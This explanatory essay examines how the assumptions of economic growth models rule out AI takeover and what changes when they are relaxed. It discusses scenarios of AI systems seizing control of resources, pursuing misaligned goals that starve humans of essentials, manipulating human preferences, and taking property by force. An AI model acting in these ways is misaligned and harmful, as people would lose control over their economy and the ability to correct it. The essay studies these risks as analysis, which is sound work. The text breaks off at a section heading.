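# How the assumptions of macroeconomic models exclude AI takeover, and what happens when they are relaxed

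## What a growth model contains and what it means for it to rule out a takeover

A macroeconomic growth model is a small set of equations describing how an economy's total output changes over years and decades. Economists use such models to study how much faster output might grow with artificial intelligence, what would happen to wages, and how income would divide between workers and owners. Much of this work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI able to do every economically valuable task without human help. Some AI researchers and economists warn that such AI could also take control of the economy away from people. Most growth models cannot represent that outcome because only people consume, own and make decisions in their equations, whatever numbers are put into them.

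### The standard growth model

In 1956 the economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, described an economy with only one good, which people can either consume or keep as capital. Most growth models of AI still start from his set-up. It has two factors of production, or classes of input: capital K, the accumulated machines and buildings, and labour L, people's work. A production function gives the output Y that any combination of them yields:

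Y = F(K, L)

Economists usually choose F so that more of either input raises output, each extra unit of one input adds less than the unit before, and doubling both inputs doubles output. The last property is called constant returns to scale. A common choice is a Cobb–Douglas function, such as Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3). With 1,000 units of capital and 1,000 workers, output is 1,000. Doubling the capital alone raises output to about 1,260. With no workers, output is zero however much capital there is.

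This equation already separates people from the things they own, although it doesn't describe anyone's behaviour. Labour in Solow's model grows only with the population, at a rate he takes as given, and he notes in a footnote that "capital cannot be used to produce labor". A machine that could do a worker's job would break that condition.

Next comes the choice between consuming and saving. Solow had people save a fixed fraction of income. A later version, the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans or neoclassical growth model, derives saving from what people want. Acemoglu (2016), in *Economic Growth Lectures 5 and 6*, presents this as its only difference from the earlier model, and calls it a workhorse for many areas of macroeconomics. A representative household, a single imagined consumer whose choices stand for those of the whole population, picks the path of consumption C that makes the following sum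 as large as possible:

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt

Here u(C) is utility, the satisfaction that the household gets from consuming, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures its impatience. With a constant population, consumption in the solution grows at the rate (F_K − δ − ρ)/η, where F_K is the extra output from one more unit of capital, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its appeal. The household puts off consumption whenever the return on capital more than compensates it for waiting. The household is the only party in the model with an ultimate goal, which is human consumption. Economists often replace the household with a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates all resources to maximise a stated measure of welfare. In the basic model, the planner and the market produce the same path.

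Whatever the household does not consume becomes new capital, less what wears out:

dK/dt = Y − C − δK

If output is 1,000, the household consumes 800, and 5% of a capital stock of 1,000 wears out, the stock grows by 150. Output can only be consumed or invested, and the household sets both amounts by choosing C. None of it goes to an AI system's own projects, to guarding property, or to thieves.

The last piece is the market. Firms hire workers at a wage w and rent capital at a price R, and they treat both prices as given. When such prices also balance supply and demand in every market, the economy is in competitive equilibrium. A firm maximises F(K, L) − wL − RK, so it hires until the last worker adds exactly w to output and rents until the last machine adds exactly R. Each factor therefore earns its marginal product, w = F_L and R = F_K. In the Cobb–Douglas example with 1,000 of each input,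 the wage is two thirds of a unit and the rental price one third. Wages then total about 667 and capital income about 333, which together use up the whole output of 1,000. Constant returns to scale guarantee that this always happens:

Y = wL + RK

No profit remains, so "ownership of firms does not need to be specified", as Acemoglu (2024) notes in *14.452 Economic Growth*. He does specify that households own all the labour and capital and rent the capital to firms, so all of Y goes to households. Firms only choose quantities, the capital they rent produces the output given by F, and no manager, machine or government has any other decision to make.

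### AI takeover in economic terms

An AI takeover is the sudden or gradual loss of human control over the main decisions about how resources are used. In a growth model, these decisions include how to divide output between consumption and investment, what work capital does, and where its earnings go. Outside the model, they include the political and military decisions on which the others depend. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses nearly the same definition: after a takeover, AI makes the most important decisions by itself and people cannot interfere.

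Older accounts of AI takeover describe a rapid seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, contrasts these with newer accounts in which people lose influence bit by bit. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the means by which people steer large institutions, such as voting and consumer choice. This can happen without any single event that marks the change.

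Growiec and Prettner give an economic reason to expect something similar. A firm that hands decisions to AI can cut costs and take market share from rivals that keep slower human managers, so even firms that would prefer to keep some discretion may have to give it up. They also describe a more direct route, in which AI systems may pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so such systems would try to acquire them. Neither route requires the AI to be conscious or hostile.

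Delegation alone does not meet the definition, because people who delegate power can usually take it back, as shareholders can from managers and voters can from governments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence or a temporary loss of control does not qualify. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones. A reasonable person could accept the definition but doubt this forecast.

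The definition also doesn't cover a small group of people who use AI to rule everyone else, because those people would still control the AI. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control.

Humans could even live well after a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for a future in which humans stay numerous and materially prosperous but have no say in where civilization goes. In "cornucopia", the best scenario Growiec and Prettner consider, a benevolent AI has already taken over and runs the economy to maximise human utility.

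Unemployment is a separate matter from takeover. Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In that economy, wages converge to the cost of the computing resources that would reproduce a person's work, and the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for human work, converges to zero. People could still own every data centre and decide what it does, living on capital income as some wealthy people do now. People could also all have jobs in an economy where AI systems set the tasks and nobody could overrule them.

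Inequality concerns how income and wealth are divided among humans, which is a separate question from whether AI has taken over. If one person owned and directed every machine, inequality would be extreme without an AI takeover. Incomes could also be equal after a takeover, if an AI that nobody could overrule paid every person the same allowance. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) let a fraction ζ of AI income leave the population, as profits leave a country when foreigners own its factories, and measure inequality only in the income that people receive. With ζ at 0.4, people receive 60% of AI income before tax, and may share it evenly or very unevenly. They observe that inequality within the population is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the rest.

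### What "ruled out by construction" means

A model rules out an outcome by construction when no parameter values can produce it, because the model's equations cannot represent it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, such as ρ and δ.

Solow's basic model rules out unemployment by assumption. It uses the same quantity for the number of people available for work and the number employed, which Solow acknowledged amounts to assuming permanent full employment, so unemployment cannot occur at any parameter values. His framework does allow capital per worker to grow without limit, but whether it does depends on the production function and parameters chosen. With a Cobb–Douglas function and no technical progress, it never does, because the economy settles into balanced growth, with capital, labour and output all growing at the same constant rate. But Solow also drew the curve for an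 economy that is productive enough and saves enough for capital per worker to grow without limit.

Economists teach that growth models suit some questions and not others. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University say the basic growth model is useless for analysing business cycles, monetary policy or unemployment, but recommend it for working out the contributions of capital and technical progress to growth. Economists don't take the absence of recessions from the model as a forecast that recessions will stop.

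Takeover is in the same position as unemployment. A short calculation is enough to show it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey models of full automation, and their simplest case makes machines perfect substitutes for workers, so that one can stand in completely for the other:

Y = AK + BL

A and B measure how productive machines and workers are. The labour share is BL/(AK + BL). If machines and workers each produce 1 unit, the labour share is one half. If capital accumulates until machines produce 99 units while workers still produce 1, the labour share is 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as capital grows. But when households own the capital, their income is wL + RK, which equals Y, so they receive 100% of total income however much of it machines produce. The household also keeps choosing C, and therefore how much to invest. No values of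 A, B, ρ and δ in such a model can make people lose their income to AI or their say over investment.

Simplifying is reasonable, since a model with every feature of a real economy would be as hard to understand as the economy. "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true", Solow wrote in his opening line. But he called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and argued that crucial assumptions ought to be reasonably realistic. He applied this test to the Harrod–Domar model, in which an economy balances on a knife-edge between growing unemployment and prolonged inflation. Solow traced the knife-edge to the assumption that production needs labour and capital in fixed proportions. When he let firms substitute one for the other, the knife-edge disappeared. By the same test, the assumption that humans own all capital may be harmless in a paper about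 how fast output can grow, but it is crucial to any argument that people will stay rich, or stay in charge, after full automation.

### Three treatments of takeover

Most growth models of AI cannot represent a takeover. The summary table in Trammell and Korinek's survey covers growth, the labour share and wages in about a dozen scenarios, including some in which output would become infinite in finite time if the equations held for ever. Existential risk appears in the survey's conclusion, which discusses how to prepare for dangerous AI, but not in the equations. Leaving it out is defensible for questions about growth rates, but it means that the results are no evidence either way about whether humans would keep control of AI.

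Other models take the probability of takeover as given. Growiec and Prettner, for example, ask how much risk a social planner would accept and what the planner would pay to remove it. Such a model can show how much a takeover would matter, but its equations cannot show what makes one more or less likely. Growiec and Prettner discuss causes, such as competitive pressure, only in their prose. The fraction ζ in the accounts of Growiec and colleagues has the same limitation because they choose its value and do not derive it, though ζ is a share of income, not a probability.

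A few models generate loss of control through their own mechanisms. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people define what they want, machines carry it out, and a shrinking group of overstretched people answers for the results. AI agents produce work that does well on everything firms can measure but fails on what people wanted and could not measure. As these hidden failures accumulate, the market drifts towards a "Hollow Economy", where measured output is high, but the benefit to people collapses and they have little real control. The drift is avoidable in the model, and occurs when the economy lacks shared ways to check what agents do and a proper price on liability for their mistakes. Because the model derives loss of control as one of several possible results, a reader who doubts it can look for the step in the mechanism that fails.

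### Six assumptions that settle the matter

In the standard model, six assumptions between them decide whether a takeover can appear. Several are so familiar that authors seldom state them.

| Question | Standard answer | Where it enters the model | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose consumption is the goal? | That of human households | C in u(C) | AI systems using resources for ends of their own |
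| What kind of input is AI? | Capital, or an improvement in technology | K, or the productivity terms in F | AI that acts, earns or owns |
| Does human input stay essential? | Often yes | The shape of F, as when output is zero without L | An economy that runs without people |
| Who receives capital income? | Households | RK, as part of household income | Income that AI systems keep |
| Who decides what capital does? | The firm that rents it | The firm's choice of K and L | Machines that depart from their instructions |
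| What enforces ownership? | Nothing in the model; every claim simply holds | No term for seizure or defence in dK/dt | Theft, conquest and the cost of preventing them |

Kulveit's essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026) questions several of these assumptions. It argues that most economic modelling of the period after human-level AI is irrelevant or misleading because it leaves them unexamined. Other readers dispute this claim.

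Relaxing one assumption often changes less than one might expect, because the others still hold. Trammell and Korinek drop the assumption that human work is essential, so their model economies can grow without people, but no AI system in them has goals or property. Growiec and colleagues let income go to autonomous AI without modelling what the AI does with it. In a market model, an AI needs income to buy anything and goals of its own to have a reason to spend it. Even an AI with both could acquire things only through lawful trade, as long as the model assumes that every property claim holds automatically.

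## The representative household: only human consumption counts as the goal

A growth model whose only goal is the representative household's consumption merges millions of people into one consumer and leaves out any consumer who is not a person. Economists have argued about the merging for decades, but far less about the exclusion.

### When many consumers behave like one

An economy has a representative household if total consumption and saving look as though one household had chosen them within one budget (Özak, *Foundations of Neoclassical Growth*, graduate lecture notes). An economy of identical households meets this definition trivially. If households differ in income, tastes and patience, the general problem is too hard to solve, so most macroeconomists assume that a representative household exists.

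The economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 what this assumption requires. Each household's satisfaction, given prices p and its own income y_i, must take the form

v_i(p, y_i) = a_i(p) + b(p) y_i

The term a_i can differ between households, but b must be the same for all of them, so everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. Suppose poor families spend 50 cents of an extra dollar on food and rich families spend 10 cents. Moving $100 from rich to poor then raises the demand for food by $40, although total income has not changed. A single consumer whose income had not changed would not buy more food. If both groups spend 30 cents, the transfer does not change the demand for food. Jamilov (2023) derives the condition in *Lecture 0* by shifting wealth between people and asking when total demand stays the same.

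Without some such restriction, almost any pattern of total demand can come from households that each behave rationally. Özak calls this result, the Debreu–Mantel–Sonnenschein theorem, a severe warning against assuming a representative household, but adds that fairly realistic tastes and limits on the distribution of income rule out the most extreme patterns. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative's preferences can have the same structure as the population's only if each person's utility is linear, so that the thousandth unit of consumption satisfies as much as the first. Growth models usually assume that each additional unit satisfies less than the one before.

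In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) made the best-known attack on the representative agent, writing that it "deserves a decent burial". Economists had adopted it because they wanted models built on individual choice that also had a single stable equilibrium, which a model with many rational individuals does not guarantee. Kirman objected that a group of maximisers need not act like a single maximiser. Even if it does so today, a policy that affects people differently can change that. And when data contradict a representative-agent model, economists cannot tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or only the assumption that one person can represent everyone.

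Kirman's remaining objection is about welfare: a representative consumer can make the same choices as the population does in total, yet rank outcomes in the opposite order from the people it represents. In an example Kirman takes from Michael Jerison, two people both prefer situation b to situation a, but the representative consumer whose purchases match their combined purchases prefers a. Growth models can have this problem because they use the household's utility to judge which future is better as well as to predict saving.

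All four objections are about differences among people, but Gorman's condition applies to any buyer. An AI system that spent its extra income on chips and electricity would violate it, so one household could not represent both people and AI buyers. A model that contains both needs a separate term for the AI.

### Many households, all of them human

Models with many unequal households answer much of Kirman's criticism, and they can produce very bad outcomes for people. *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Larry Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeff Sachs, is a good example. People in this model work when young, either writing code or serving as priests, and live on their savings when old. They leave nothing to their children. Code and physical capital produce all the output.

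In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff describes what happens when code suddenly lasts longer and does more. Demand for programmers jumps, their wages rise, and priests retrain as programmers. The young save more out of their higher wages, which adds capital and raises output further. But the durable code piles up, and wages fall as new programmers compete with code whose writers have retired or died. Each generation's capital comes from what it saved when young, so lower wages mean less capital, and output can end up lower than if the code had never improved. Kotlikoff argues that this result doesn't appear in models with one infinitely lived household, because such a household automatically shares its gains with its descendants.

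People in *Robots Are Us* can therefore become poorer than their grandparents without losing control of anything. The savers own the shrinking capital stock, decide how much to add to it, and do all the consuming. The code has no income or goals of its own. Kotlikoff says the root problem is lost jobs and purchasing power, not rogue robots.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a model of AI and stock prices, includes an abrupt leap in AI that humanity survives but that reduces the representative household's consumption. Total consumption jumps, but the household's share of it drops. If total consumption doubled from 100 units to 200 and the household's share fell from 80% to 30%, the household's consumption would fall from 80 units to 60. The rest goes to the model's only other consumers, "AI owners", who are also human and hold private AI capital as investors.

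Adding more households to the model would not help, because a finer breakdown of human incomes still leaves out income that no human receives. Growiec and colleagues sketch an economy in which inequality among humans may decline even though autonomous AI accumulates capital alongside people and captures all the extra growth.

### Replacing the goal

Growiec and Prettner keep the single goal of the standard model and change what it refers to. Their equations start at the moment of takeover. An aligned AI, one whose goals are compatible with long-run human flourishing, solves this problem:

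maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C − δK

A benevolent human planner would solve the same one. An AI that does not care about people solves another:

maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C† − δK

Here C† is some good other than the one that keeps people alive. Growiec and Prettner use paperclips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's cartoon example. Every unit of output goes either to paperclips or to machines that make more paperclips. Human consumption is zero, so the probability of human survival is zero from the start.

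The aligned and misaligned problems differ only in the dagger, so they have the same solution if they share the same impatience ρ, utility function, technology and starting capital. Consumption grows at the rate (F_K − δ − ρ)/η in both, and output, investment and growth match in every year. Total GDP is therefore the same whether the human population is flourishing or extinct. For example, if output is 1,000, of which 800 is consumed and 200 invested, these figures are the same whether the 800 units are food or paperclips.

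This equivalence needs two conditions. First, production must not depend on people, or output would collapse when they died. Growiec and Prettner assume full automation, which makes output roughly proportional to capital. Second, the AI must be exactly as impatient as the household. A more patient AI would invest more, and the economy would grow faster. Suppose each unit of capital yields 0.30 units of output a year, 5% of capital wears out each year, and η is 1. A household with ρ at 5% then chooses growth of 20% a year, and an AI with ρ at 1% chooses 24%, so the economy without people is doing better if judged by growth alone.

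The standard model has only one good, so it can't show the difference, which anyone who looked at what the economy was producing would notice.

### Goals that are too narrow or too wide

An AI could also do great harm while pursuing something close to what people want. In what Growiec and Prettner call a too narrow proxy, human consumption has two parts, C = C₁ + C₂, and the AI's goal includes only the first:

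maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C₁) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

C₂ uses up output and adds nothing to the AI's goal, so the AI cuts it to the minimum, usually zero. If C₂ is fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature, people die. They may not die straight away, because supplying C₁ without C₂ could require a technology that nobody has invented yet. Until it is invented, people get both and cannot tell from their consumption that the AI's goal is incomplete.

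*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values, all of which compete for limited resources, and gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. It proves that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise an included one, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

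One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about the sum of four quantities: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four quantities to sum to no more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each quantity at 5. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, a system that maximises only the sum of ad revenue and engagement will push those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.

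A drop from 20 to 14 is not a catastrophe, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their first theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Roughly, the neglected attributes must be able to fall far enough, and gains in the others must be unable to compensate. Oxygen plausibly meets both conditions, but many things that people value do not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who revises the robot's goal at regular intervals can end up better off. This remedy requires a designer who is still in charge, so it is unavailable after a takeover as Growiec and Prettner define it.

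A goal can also include too much. With a "too wide" proxy, the AI maximises u(C, C†), where C is everything people want and C† is something lethal to them. Growiec and Prettner suggest bacteria that are useful for producing energy from biomass but deadly to humans, or an addictive drug that did not exist when the AI's values became fixed. Because the AI also values C, it may give people plenty of what they want until C† kills them.

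All of these problems replace one all-powerful planner with another. People and AI systems with different aims never meet in the same market.

### Humans and machines as the same kind of entity

They do meet in a framework that the economist Anton Korinek presented in several talks from 2018 on. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) starts from the observation that standard economics describes people and machines in parallel ways but in different words.

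| What the entity does | Humans in standard models | Machines in standard models | Either one in Korinek's framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses resources | Consumption | Investment | Absorbs resources to maintain itself, improve and multiply |
| Contributes to production | Labour | Capital services | Supplies a factor of production |
| Behaves | According to preferences | According to technology | As if maximising a utility or growth function |
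| Changes in number | Population growth | Accumulation less wear | Growth that depends on the resources absorbed |

Let N_h be the number of humans and N_m the number of machines, and let x_h and x_m be what each one absorbs. The economy then has a single resource constraint and one growth rule for both groups:

x_h N_h + x_m N_m = Y

N_i (next period) = G_i(x_i) × N_i

Production uses human work, machine work and a factor T in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The subsistence level s_i is the resource absorption at which a group's numbers stay constant. Machines fit this description as long as they absorb resources and multiply when they get more of them.

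Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, derives the standard model as a special case of a more general one by fixing the number of humans at one representative agent and letting machines accumulate like ordinary capital. The usual division into consumers and things is therefore an extra restriction, and economists can drop it and keep the rest of the theory.

Korinek's simplest example lets machines replace human workers:

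Y = T^α (A_h N_h + A_m N_m)^(1−α)

For example, suppose T is 1, α is one half, a person supplies 1 unit of work, and a person and a machine each need 1 unit of output to subsist. Without machines, the population settles at 1 and output is 1. If a machine supplies fewer than 2 units of work, it uses more output than it adds, so machines can only reduce the human population. If it supplies 4 units, having some machines allows a larger human population, which peaks at about 1.33 with 0.67 machines and an output of 2. At this point a machine adds exactly the 1 unit of output it needs. A person adds only 0.25 units and covers the other 0.75 units of subsistence from the rent on land and energy.

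The same technology can also support 4 machines and no people, with an output of 4, twice that of the economy that supports the most people. Korinek describes such a machine-only economy as well-functioning, and says it is a fallacy to think that production needs human customers. In his framework, machines can buy what robots make even if, as Kotlikoff fears, no person can afford it.

A range of steady states is possible between these two extremes, and which one the economy reaches depends on who controls the fixed factor, not on the technology. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists the ways in which machines could increase their share of resources. Within a market, they could start with some property, or accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside the market, they could extract income through superior intelligence, or take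 it by force.

In a January 2018 talk, Korinek concludes that if machine productivity keeps growing, the value of human work and the number of humans both shrink towards zero, with three exceptions. Humans survive if AI systems have no property rights, so that people keep all the rents; if AI has no use for the fixed factors that human goods require; or if human work stays essential to something AI needs.

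Birth rates in rich countries cast doubt on the assumption that population follows income, as the economist Thomas Malthus believed in 1798. But the grim result does not require people to multiply whenever they get richer. In one version from the 2019 talk, population shrinks only when people absorb less than subsistence. Whether competition for land and energy could push human incomes that low depends mainly on who owns the land and energy.

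### When spending by AI counts as consumption

Growth models follow the national accounts, in which households consume and firms invest. As Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same. The accounts, however, count a family's groceries as final consumption, which is part of GDP, and a data centre's electricity as a business cost, which statisticians subtract when they calculate the value the business has added.

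In a 2019 talk, Korinek divided US GDP for 2018 into what humans and machines absorb. Of the $20.4 trillion total, human absorption (consumption) was $13.9 trillion and machine absorption (investment) was $3.6 trillion. Most of the rest was government spending, which humans and machines share. Korinek warns that the machine figure is far too low, because the accounts record most of what intelligent machines absorb as an intermediate cost. The GDP of an economy that increasingly served machines might therefore match that of the aligned economy, as in Growiec and Prettner's equations, or fall well short of it if accountants recorded C† as an intermediate cost.

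A server's electricity is an input cost as long as the server works for someone else's purposes, just as hay is for a farmer's horse. Kulveit's essay on post-AGI economics uses ownership and goals to decide when an AI system counts as a consumer. If AI systems own capital and spend it on their own aims, their spending should probably count as consumption. A model without AI consumption has to record this spending as investment, which in the standard model exists only to raise human consumption later.

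### Preferences that AI could change

The standard model holds the household's utility function u and its impatience ρ fixed. Economists usually leave the origin of tastes to other disciplines, which does little harm for most questions about saving or taxes but matters more if AI can change what people want.

Kulveit compares adults living with far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with parents. The child has real preferences, but the parents can usually alter them, sometimes through pressure or manipulation, but often just by pointing out consequences or introducing the child to something new. The child knows much less than they do, and tends to absorb their religion and their feelings about their country. A patchwork of laws protects children from some kinds of influence and allows others. Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection from AI, and that economists could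 then no longer assume that people are the best judges of their own interests.

The equations would not show this sort of influence. Suppose an AI system persuaded people to want whatever suited its own plans. The household would still own everything, receive all income and choose C to maximise u(C). It would satisfy every condition for being in charge, even though the AI had determined its preferences, u. Replacing C with C† at least changes the model's goal explicitly.

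Evidence that this is happening is thin. "Algorithms are already manipulating humans", Korinek says in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, which cites Facebook's news feed and its possible influence on elections. But Facebook built the feed to sell advertising, so the case is evidence of a company influencing its users through software, and only weak evidence about software with aims of its own. The comparison with childhood is also limited, because adults can consult several advisers, and rival AI systems might expose one another's manipulation. It is unclear how well that would work if every adviser were far more capable than the person. Economists have studied how families and cultures pass on preferences but, as Kulveit notes, macroeconomic papers about advanced AI seldom draw on this work.

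### Would an aligned AI consume anything?

One could reply that a model with human consumption as its only goal would correctly describe a well-aligned AI, which would want nothing for itself and would use chips and electricity only to serve people. Growiec and Prettner's aligned problem contains no C†. Where Korinek's economy supports the most people, machines use exactly what their upkeep requires. Korinek says one can interpret this either as humans owning the machines or as the machines being "emancipated but broke".

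The reply is correct about consumption, but control is a separate matter. A human planner and an aligned AI solve the same equations, so the model looks the same whichever of them is in control. In Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia scenario, an aligned AI has taken over completely, and human consumption is still as high as possible.

It is also unclear which u an aligned AI should maximise. Growiec and Prettner consider three classic candidates. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utility, following Jeremy Bentham, would count extra people as a gain and might aim for a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. An AI that maximised average utility, a position they associate with John Stuart Mill, would prefer a small population, and they note that its methods could range from birth control to killing. An AI that cared only about the worst-off person, following John Rawls,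 would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount. All three are recognisable theories of human welfare, but many people would object to living under any of them. Kirman's welfare objection applies here too, except that the AI would put the representative household's preferences into effect.

Whether an AI is aligned also depends on whose goals it is judged against. In the talk *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) distinguishes an AI that accomplishes its operator's goals from one that serves society's. A recommendation engine that maximises engagement and polarises its users meets its operator's goals but not society's. Such an AI may have no goals of its own and still direct resources away from most people. Korinek also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within objectives set by people from AI that interprets or sets the objectives, and thinks economists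 have barely begun to study either kind.

Finally, the dispute is about whether advanced AI will be aligned, and a modeller who leaves out C† assumes that it will be. If the model includes C†, it can still be zero, but the modeller then has to explain why an AI would choose that.

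## Labour and capital: AI classified as a thing that people own

Growth models exclude AI takeover through the production function, Y = F(K, L), as well as through the household's goal. Economists usually count AI as part of capital, K, and all capital is property, so they assume that people own AI before solving the model.

### What the two categories assume

An investor who wants twice as many lorries can order them, but labour grows only with the population. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses population growth of 0.7% a year for 2025, falling to 0.5% by 2045. At 0.7%, a workforce takes about a century to double.

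Labour and capital also differ in who can own them. A worker sells hours of work for the wage w, and nobody can buy the worker. The owner of a machine can rent it out, sell it or scrap it.

The distinction between labour and capital also assumes that people make decisions and capital does not, although this appears in no equation. Kulveit's essay on post-AGI economics gives the example of a tractor, which makes a farmer more productive but decides very little and can't learn a new task as the farmer can.

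Until recently these properties nearly always came together. The things investors could order in large numbers did not make decisions, so economists had little reason to distinguish between the properties. The division between labour and capital is also useful because statisticians can measure wages and profits separately. Sytsma notes that capital's share of income, excluding housing, has been fairly flat over the decades.

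AI has some properties of capital and some of labour. Companies buy and own it, as they do capital. Growiec and Prettner point out that digital code can also be copied perfectly at no cost and run on any available hardware, whereas a person's cognitive powers stay in one brain. But AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, also do work that used to need an employee, and they can pick up new tasks. Kulveit adds that it is an open question who will own AI systems. People might own them as they own machines, or in a way that is closer to slavery, or the systems might own themselves.

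Investors can therefore build up something that works like labour as fast as they can build up a manufactured good. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, bases the estimate on chip sales and an index of chip performance. The index, which Li (2026) sets out in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, counts memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. At 4.6 times a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. One year's growth isn't a trend, but the doubling time would still be far shorter than a century if growth slowed considerably.

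Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many hours of work AI agents could supply. They use projected shipments of the memory chips that limit production to calculate how many agents the resulting processors could run. If the agents ran day and night, the compute produced over two years could supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The estimate doesn't measure output, and the quality of the agents' work varies. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could hold the hardware back, and that demand may not keep up with supply.

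### Slaves, skills and corporations

Slavery shows that the boundary between labour and capital is a legal one. Slave owners bought people, sold them and borrowed against them, so in the owners' accounts these people were capital. They were also workers who learned trades, made plans and resisted. An economist who counted them as capital could have predicted a plantation's output quite well but not a revolt, because capital in the model never acts against its owner. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, a revolt that began in 1791 ended with the formerly enslaved population in control of the country. The comparison with AI is limited. Enslaved people wanted freedom because they were human, but people disagree about whether AI systems will want anything that conflicts with their owners' wishes.

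The legal label also affects what counts as consumption in the national accounts. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes observes that if a government replaced slavery with another system that worked the same way, the workers' food would presumably count as final consumption instead of a business cost. GDP would then jump immediately, although nothing real had changed.

Human capital, the economist's name for skills and knowledge, has features of both labour and capital. People build it up by investing in education and training, as they build up machines by investing in them, but nobody can separate it from the person who has it. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first must find or train one, whereas a company that has trained an AI model can run the same skill on ten thousand servers, or sell it. So human capital, which one of Byrnes's readers suggested as the best existing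 category for AI, describes how AI acquires its abilities but not how those abilities spread.

Corporations, a third awkward case, own property, sign contracts and employ people, so the law already lets something that isn't human hold capital. Growth models can ignore this because the shareholders and directors behind a corporation are people. But if an AI system made a company's management decisions, it could direct the company's property without owning anything itself. One reader of Kulveit's essay proposed modelling advanced AI as a firm because others in the economy deal with a firm's decisions and can't tell what made them.

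### Do the two words mislead economists?

Byrnes thinks the terms "labour" and "capital" tie many intuitions about how something behaves to a superficial difference, which is whether it is made of flesh and blood. By AI, he means a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as found companies, carry out research and learn new skills. Someone who has seen films about robots would ask what such an AI wants and who would hold power over it. Byrnes says that people trained in economics classify it as capital, like injection-moulding machines, and stop asking these questions.

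Byrnes also argues that economists' intuitions about labour and about manufactured products lead to contradictory conclusions about the price of AI. Economists expect a growing workforce to find more work to do, so a larger supply of labour need not make it worthless. They also expect a manufactured product to get cheaper as its makers gain experience. AI of this kind would fall under both rules. If there is always more valuable work for it and each copy costs less than the one before, making more copies stays profitable, and Byrnes concludes that the market never reaches equilibrium. He cites humanity as a precedent, since it grew from a few thousand hominins to 8 billion people with an economy of $80 trillion.

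Several economists replied to him. Growiec agreed and said his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people control. Another wrote that economists have trained themselves to see capital only as something that makes workers more productive.

Others objected, and one pointed out that a market is in equilibrium whenever supply matches demand at the current price, even if all three are changing fast, and that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the feedback. Byrnes answered that producers redesign their products around shortages, and that a powerful computer can be built from sugar, water and oxygen, since the human brain is one. The objection about equilibrium is correct by definition, and many growth models describe economies that expand forever while every market clears. Byrnes's remaining claim is about speed, which depends on how quickly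 the supply of physical inputs can grow.

A more damaging objection is that economists may leave out AI systems that start businesses or stage coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of it, not because the word "capital" has misled them. Tyler Cowen, one of the economists Byrnes criticises, has written that AI is partly an increase in labour supply, partly an increase in capital and partly a rise in productivity, so he does not think of it only as capital. Byrnes replied that he objects to economists who have never considered such AI, not to those who have considered it and judge it unlikely. He conceded that computer scientists and soldiers have blind spots too. His evidence comes from conversation and reading, not a survey, and his diagnosis of individual economists may well be wrong. But a model that includes AI in K still treats it as property, whatever its author believes.

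### Comparative advantage

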